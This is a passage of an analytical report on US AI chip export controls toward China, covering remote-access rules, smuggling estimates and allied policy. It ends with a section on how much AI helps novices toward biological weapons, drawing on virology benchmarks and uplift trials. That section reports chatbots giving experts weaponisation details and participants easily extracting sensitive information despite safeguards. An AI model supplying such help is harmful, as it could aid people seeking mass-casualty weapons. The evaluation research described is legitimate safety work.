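Under the new policy, a Chinese company could get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai on easier terms than for one in Kuala Lumpur, because Chinese companies still faced a presumption of denial for data centres outside China. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without buying any chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre to get a licence if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule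 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could presumably stay below it by renting from unconnected providers. That would be enough for many smaller jobs, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working closely together.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting to a Chinese developer above the limit, its owner needs American permission. Data centres that were already doing this must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

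Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

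This rule is legally weaker than the older ones because, like the order against Anthropic, it conflicts with the bureau's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had itself backed the Remote Access Security Act. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, according to the bureau's announcement (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

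### The bills in Congress

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that leaders in Congress had agreed by 4 December to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills are likely to become law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress more say over changes to the rules and restrict remote access.
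- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep a different chip bill out of the defence act. Its position weakened in November after media reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded. The White House had added the remote access provisions to the Overwatch Act but had not endorsed any of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

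#### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would allow several ways of checking a chip's location, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chip itself. Signals would be the strictest option, because an inspection shows only where a chip was that day and a statement is only as reliable as the company making it.

Timing a chip's replies could show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server sending the challenge, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. A reply that fast to a server in Frankfurt would rule out China, but one to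 a server in Taipei would not, because the Chinese coast is within 400 kilometres of Taipei. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another device.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). They put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This makes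 it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software for cooperative customers is easier to build than a check that withstands smugglers' attempts to evade it.

Location checks would also not prevent remote access, because a company in Beijing can use a chip that correctly reports its location as Singapore.

### Why the United States needs allies

If China could buy the best chipmaking machines, it could eventually make its own advanced chips, and American limits on Nvidia's exports would matter much less. The United States cannot block those purchases alone, because the key suppliers include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

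Since 2019, the Dutch government has withheld the licence ASML needs to export its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. After an agreement with the United States and Japan in early 2023, it began requiring licences that September for the better machines of the previous generation. It added two older models a year later. Japan has required licences since July 2023 for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, coating and etching chips. Neither government named China in its rules, but China was widely understood to be the target.

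The United States has rewarded countries that adopt controls equivalent to its own. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea or Taiwan, from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* also lets exporters send some other technologies to countries with equivalent controls without a licence.

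The allies still allow more than many in Congress want. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and its engineers can maintain many of the machines it has already sold there. Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then have to impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines, but the latest would allow it with American permission.

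South Korea has mostly relied on American rules and has not imposed similar controls of its own. The foreign direct product rule covers the high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. Both companies also make ordinary memory chips at large factories in China that need American equipment. At the end of 2025, Washington replaced their standing permission to import this equipment with yearly approvals. Seoul therefore has equally good reasons to cooperate with the United States and to avoid a complete break with China.

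TSMC follows the American rules, and Taiwan has added restrictions of its own. In June 2025 the government put Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply them.

#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a chip alliance. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the launch without signing.

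The signatories promised to cooperate on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers. They also promised to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration is not legally binding, does not name China, and does not list any goods that members must refuse to sell.

Signing it does not secure access to American chips either. The November rule imposed licence requirements on Singapore and, according to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates. The firm also expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, who need individual approval from the bureau before factories can rely on their data sheets.

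### What a trade framework would add

The chip trade that Amodei reportedly proposed at Évian could fill several of these gaps. Members would adopt the same controls under their own laws, so enforcement would depend less on the reach of American law. The South Korean government, for example, would stop memory sales that American rules now restrict. Customs agencies could share the names of suspicious buyers, and a company refused in one country could not simply try another.

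Members would presumably also get benefits in return, such as chips without individual licences and advance notice of rule changes. The AI Diffusion Rule offered its top tier of countries some of these benefits, but the US government wrote it alone and dropped it four months later. A negotiated framework would be harder for one government to abandon.

A chip framework would have to bind the United States too. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. A member that wanted an exception needed the others' consent. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto over each other's sales, and it includes Russia. If a chip framework worked like CoCom, Trump could not have approved H200 sales to China without Dutch and Japanese consent. The two countries could have objected that Washington was asking their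 companies to give up Chinese customers while it planned to collect 25% on Nvidia's sales to China.

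## Do the chip controls work, and what do they cost?

The controls have probably left China with much less AI computing power than it would otherwise have, though the exact amount is unknown. Estimates of China's share of the world total range from about 5% to 14%, depending mainly on whether they include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is less clear that the controls have held back Chinese models by a similar amount. The costs are uneven. Nvidia has so far found other buyers for its chips, while chipmaking equipment manufacturers in the Netherlands and Japan have more to lose, and their governments cannot prevent the US from changing its policy.

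### The arguments for and against exclusion

The case for exclusion starts from AI's need for computing power. Developers make models more capable largely by training them with more of it, and they need still more to run experiments and serve users. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that building AI better than people at almost everything would take millions of chips, and argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them. In his view, more efficient training methods don't remove the advantage, because the side with more chips can use those methods too. The United States and its partners also control the supply of the best chips, memory and chipmaking machines. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain.

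Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of the controls. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The controls cost Nvidia revenue, and its would-be customers buy from Huawei instead, which helps fund better Chinese chips. The United States may also lose influence over which software AI developers use. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, and switching is expensive. If Chinese developers learn to work without it, their customers in other countries might too.

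Both arguments could be right, over different periods. The controls could slow China for five years and leave Huawei stronger at the end.

### China's share of AI computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip that does half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as half of one. This measure ignores memory and software, so it understates the H20, which is good at running models but counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. It probably overstates Huawei's chips, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of their capacity idle.

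ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every way in which Chinese companies get computing power.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
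| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total, roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, is about 14% of the 20 million that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated the computing needed to train and serve China's models and arrived at about the same figure. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

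Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives lower shares. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. This figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total without rented chips is about 1.8 million, or 9%, so the sources disagree less than they seem to.

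China's own statistics are lower still. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a capacity of 788 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) on 16-bit numbers in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. That figure is for an earlier date, and companies are unlikely to have declared smuggled chips.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, each with roughly seven times the computing power of a Huawei chip on paper. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

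Memory is the tightest limit. To estimate Huawei's output, Epoch worked out where the memory for each type of chip would come from:

- about 750,000 chips use a slower, cheaper kind of memory, which China can make in quantity;
- 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 or smuggled in during 2025;
- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China;
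- 80,000 use other smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the 2024 rule took effect. Epoch expects them to use it up in 2026, so the rule is only now starting to have its full effect. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

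These are forecasts, and Huawei looks somewhat better on other measures. By total memory speed, its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But some physical evidence supports the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

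Nvidia's argument that the controls hand its market to Huawei is therefore weak for now. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, but more customers would not help it much while it lacks memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, adds that Beijing is likely to create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. It notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip in 2025, apparently to promote domestic ones.

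The argument could become stronger around 2028. Epoch expects Chinese memory production to have grown a lot by then, and Huawei would gain more from a captive market. Its software could also improve. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei can learn what to fix from failures like this, and Chinese developers have more reason to put up with them when they can't easily buy other chips.

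### Smuggled chips

Prosecutors and journalists have alleged cases of diverted or missing chips that add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware to an intermediary that sent servers on to China, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived there. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may not have gone to China.

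Epoch combined two methods to estimate the true total at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. First, it took the known cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese black-market dealers that reporters had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then allowed for buyers who bypass the dealers, which gave 700,000.

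The weakest step in Epoch's estimate is its allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with 25% as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates provide less support than they appear to, because Epoch and ChinaTalk both built on a model from the Center for a New American Security, another American think tank. The center had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. One new case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

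Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though legitimate differences in how customs agencies classify goods could explain part of it.

Epoch's central estimate of the computing power smuggled in is higher than ChinaTalk's count of what Chinese companies had bought legally from abroad, so smugglers are clearly getting around the controls. But the estimated 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's total, and smuggled chips cost more and come without Nvidia's support.

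### Rented chips

Renting is probably the largest gap in the controls and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's estimate of about one million H100-equivalents counts known projects, such as a large ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia, and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents held by large American cloud companies and estimates that 670,000 to 9 million could be left for Chinese customers after American developers have rented theirs. The cloud companies could easily narrow this range, but they don't publish the figures.

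Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending signals abroad. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but they can do that inside one building in Malaysia while the engineers sit in Beijing. Chinese practitioners also say that they train this way. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin concludes from them that frontier training in China still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which Chinese developers access through partners abroad.

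If so, until the November 2026 rule the United States made it hard for Chinese developers to own the best chips but mostly left them free to rent them. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). This estimate suggests that foreign data centres with Chinese customers had become a very large business. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

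Her answer also weakens the complaint about lost revenue, because while Nvidia cannot meet demand, it can sell a chip refused to China to someone else. Chinese companies also still order weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million graphics cards that comply with the controls, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Exclusion from China would cost Nvidia more if demand elsewhere fell.

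### What happened to the H200s

Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but for months none arrived. American officials required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reported. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, testified to Congress that shipments had been minimal. That month The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy a limited number of the chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips.

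Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this includes the H200, but that Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from it. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

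The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales. Otherwise, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 a chip or less, when a server with eight H200s was selling for about $900,000 in mainland China. The stockpile estimate comes from two unnamed people, so it may also be too high.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. Huang had lost his job the week before, and the new rule on remote access had come out the previous day. But Beijing had been rejecting the chips well before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

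An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the reported stockpile equals about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. If Beijing had let the chips in, the American licences would have undone a good part of what the controls achieved that year. China's refusal is evidence against the hope that American sales would keep it dependent on American technology, since Chinese officials clearly saw that risk and were willing to forgo the chips to avoid it.

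### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and one described them as "less than H100". He found that developers treated the shortage as manageable rather than as a crisis. They wanted more high-end chips but had reorganised their work around having fewer, and their engineers had to spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. Some also said the controls make AI less safe, because developers short of computing power cut back on testing. Graylin's contacts wanted Washington to ease its restrictions, so they had a reason to say this.

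Other evidence supports the accounts of scarcity. Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and DeepSeek still answered most users' requests on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that buyers still need them. But the price reflects Beijing's limits on imports as well as American controls, and it cannot show how much each contributed.

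China has roughly a tenth of the world's computing power, but its best models were only about six to eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's estimates. This is likely in part because a single training run uses only a small part of a country's chips, so a few well-supplied developers can keep up. A shortage of chips would do more to limit how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, though Graylin attributes some of the weak revenue to Chinese users' reluctance to pay for chatbots.

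Computing power does limit AI capability, but copying, open research and rented chips evidently weaken that limit, which is a problem for Amodei's argument. The controls look better suited to limiting how widely China can use advanced AI than to preventing it from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

### China without the controls

Any estimate of what the chip controls have achieved since 2022 depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. A rough starting point is Nvidia's 2023 statement that China had historically bought 20% to 25% of its data centre products by revenue. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be around 5 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies had probably accumulated from all sources by the end of 2025.

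That guess could easily be too high. American technology companies have greatly increased their spending, and Chinese companies might not have kept pace even without controls. Beijing might also have restricted imports anyway. It set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls, so the controls cannot be the only cause of Huawei's growth. Still, the true figure would have to be several times smaller than the guess to match what China gets now, so the controls very likely reduced the quantity.

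The controls' effect on China's chip industry is more uncertain. Graylin judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because Chinese companies have adapted permanently and further tightening will achieve less. There is strong evidence that the policy is working narrowly. The claim that it is losing ground more broadly is a prediction about the 2030s, and Epoch's figures suggest that Huawei will still be far behind at the end of this decade, as long as the allies keep better chipmaking machines out of China. If they don't, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips to China would mostly create a market for Huawei's.

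### Why allies pay a different price

ASML made about 36% of its sales in China in 2024 and expects about 20% in 2026. Tokyo Electron made around 40% of its sales there in the year to March 2025. Nvidia can redirect a chip from Shanghai to Texas within weeks, but equipment makers would find lost Chinese sales harder to replace, because much of that demand is for older types of machine that fewer customers elsewhere want. German companies are also exposed, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines. Canada and the United Kingdom sell China little chipmaking equipment, so they could join a stricter regime fairly cheaply.

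China can also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which go into chips, motors and weapons. China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium in July 2023, just after the Netherlands published its controls on lithography machines and shortly before Japan's controls took effect. It banned exports of both minerals to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory.

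Chinese retaliation against the United States can also hurt American allies. In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and some car and parts makers in Europe and Japan had to halt production lines. *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said a sudden loss of Chinese minerals would be "pretty catastrophic" for Europeans. The Vanguard USA reported that China promised countermeasures again after the American rule of November 2026, but did not say what they would be or whom they would affect.

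Washington has already eased a chip control to get minerals. SemiAnalysis reported that when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets. The trade may have been sensible, since American factories needed the magnets. But it showed that Washington would bargain over the controls, while the Netherlands and Japan had accepted lost sales and the risk of retaliation on the understanding that the controls were about security. The H200 licences made the American position even harder to defend.

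Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s only partly fixes this. As far as is publicly known, Washington's policy of considering licences for them still stands, so a new chief executive or a new deal with Beijing could restart sales. A Dutch minister who agreed to stop ASML from servicing machines in China would have to explain at home why Washington had kept the option of allowing H200 sales there.

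A coalition could share the costs more fairly. Members could build joint stockpiles of gallium and rare earths, pay for refining outside China, and promise to treat retaliation against one of them as retaliation against all. Pax Silica doesn't oblige its members to help each other in this way.

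## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Chatbots now score higher than most experts on difficult virology questions, but there is little evidence that they help untrained people much in a laboratory. In the largest trial so far, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core steps of making a harmless virus, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. It also thinks Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams working on new ones, but it has published no outside assessment confirming this.

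### Chatbots and design tools

The bioterrorism risk that Amodei reportedly raised at Évian covers two worries. One is that chatbots could help people with little training make a known pathogen. A general-purpose model can summarise the literature, plan the work and suggest why an experiment failed. People otherwise learn to do this from colleagues over several years. The other worry is that biological design tools might help an expert make something that does not exist in nature. These tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material, and they are of little use to someone who can't run a laboratory.

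Biological attacks have been very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI will close this gap by giving intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people", some of whom would eventually use it to kill on a huge scale.

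Researchers try to measure AI's contribution as uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed with AI than with only the help available without it. An alarming chatbot answer does not by itself show uplift. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the *New York Times* that several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

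Both sides could be right about the same transcript. Relman can recognise a good answer, but a novice may not be able to tell it from a bad one, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. But public information is easier for some people to find than for others. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts, told Transformer there is a stark difference between asking one question and trying, probably without success, to find all the pieces.

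### Tests of virology knowledge

In 2025 SecureBio and several partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix failed laboratory experiments. A typical question describes how someone grew a virus and what they observed, and the test-taker must identify the most likely problem. The researchers chose problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts.

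Models have improved since then. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models in May 2026, about the same as teams of top virologists. Anthropic reported a similar score for Mythos 5 in its system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks.

| Who took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | TIME |
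| Novices using mid-2025 models | 28% | Hindustan Times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | TIME |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% | TIME |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 56% | Anthropic |
| Latest models in May 2026 | 55% to 61% | Hindustan Times |

Mythos 5 scored two and a half times as high as the experts, but the marking exaggerates the difference in knowledge. Each question contains several statements, and test takers get credit only if they pick out exactly the true ones. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right 0.74⁵ = 22% of the time, which is the experts' score. Someone who judges each one correctly 89% of the time will score 56%, the same as Mythos 5. On this rough estimate, the experts were wrong about one statement in four and Mythos 5 about one in nine, which is still a large gap.

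A newer comparison uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. A language model called Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 models, while human experts scored 31%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The expert figure came from SecureBio, so the experts and the model may not have been tested under the same conditions. Like the older test, this one measures knowledge of laboratory methods, not the ability to carry them out.

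### Novices working on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this knowledge novices can get from a chatbot. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to several mid-2025 models. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.

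This is strong evidence that chatbots help novices answer questions. The comparison with experts is weaker because it rests on only ten novices, who each answered many questions, and because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were ignoring or spoiling some correct answers. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

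### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

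The researchers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to work out the procedures themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can swing a result when so few succeed.

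The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks turned out much harder than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

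Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after they knew that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It still suggests that these models gave novices a modest advantage, and it makes a fivefold or tenfold advantage unlikely.

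The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers registered their main outcome measure in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design, so there is no particular reason to distrust the result.

### Why did AI help so little?

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put in writing. Examples include keeping a culture free of contamination and recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus is "not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells". Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show how to perform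 a technique.

The researchers expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. They concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

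This weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a lasting defence. A better chatbot should make fewer mistakes about which materials to use, though it won't improve a novice's manual skill.

### The case that weapons remain hard to build

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI helps with research and planning but argues that most of the difficulty comes later. A weapon needs facilities, materials, production, testing and a means of release, and every step has to succeed. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is below 1%. The trial covered only a few such steps and provided participants with the laboratory and materials.

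The same arithmetic can also support concern, because modest improvements at each step compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all seven would rise about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8%.

However, the trial provides no evidence that gains multiply like this. If they did, three steps at 1.4 times each would make people nearly three times as likely to finish the core sequence, but the pooled model's estimate was only 1.3 times. Someone careful enough to succeed at one step is more likely to succeed at the next, with or without AI, so the steps are not independent. Olvera's estimate of below 1% also assumes independent steps, so it understates a capable team's chances.

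Sceptics also cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and apparently killed nobody with them. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, by contrast, killed more than a dozen people. If a rich organisation failed to make biological weapons work after years of effort, a lone amateur with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

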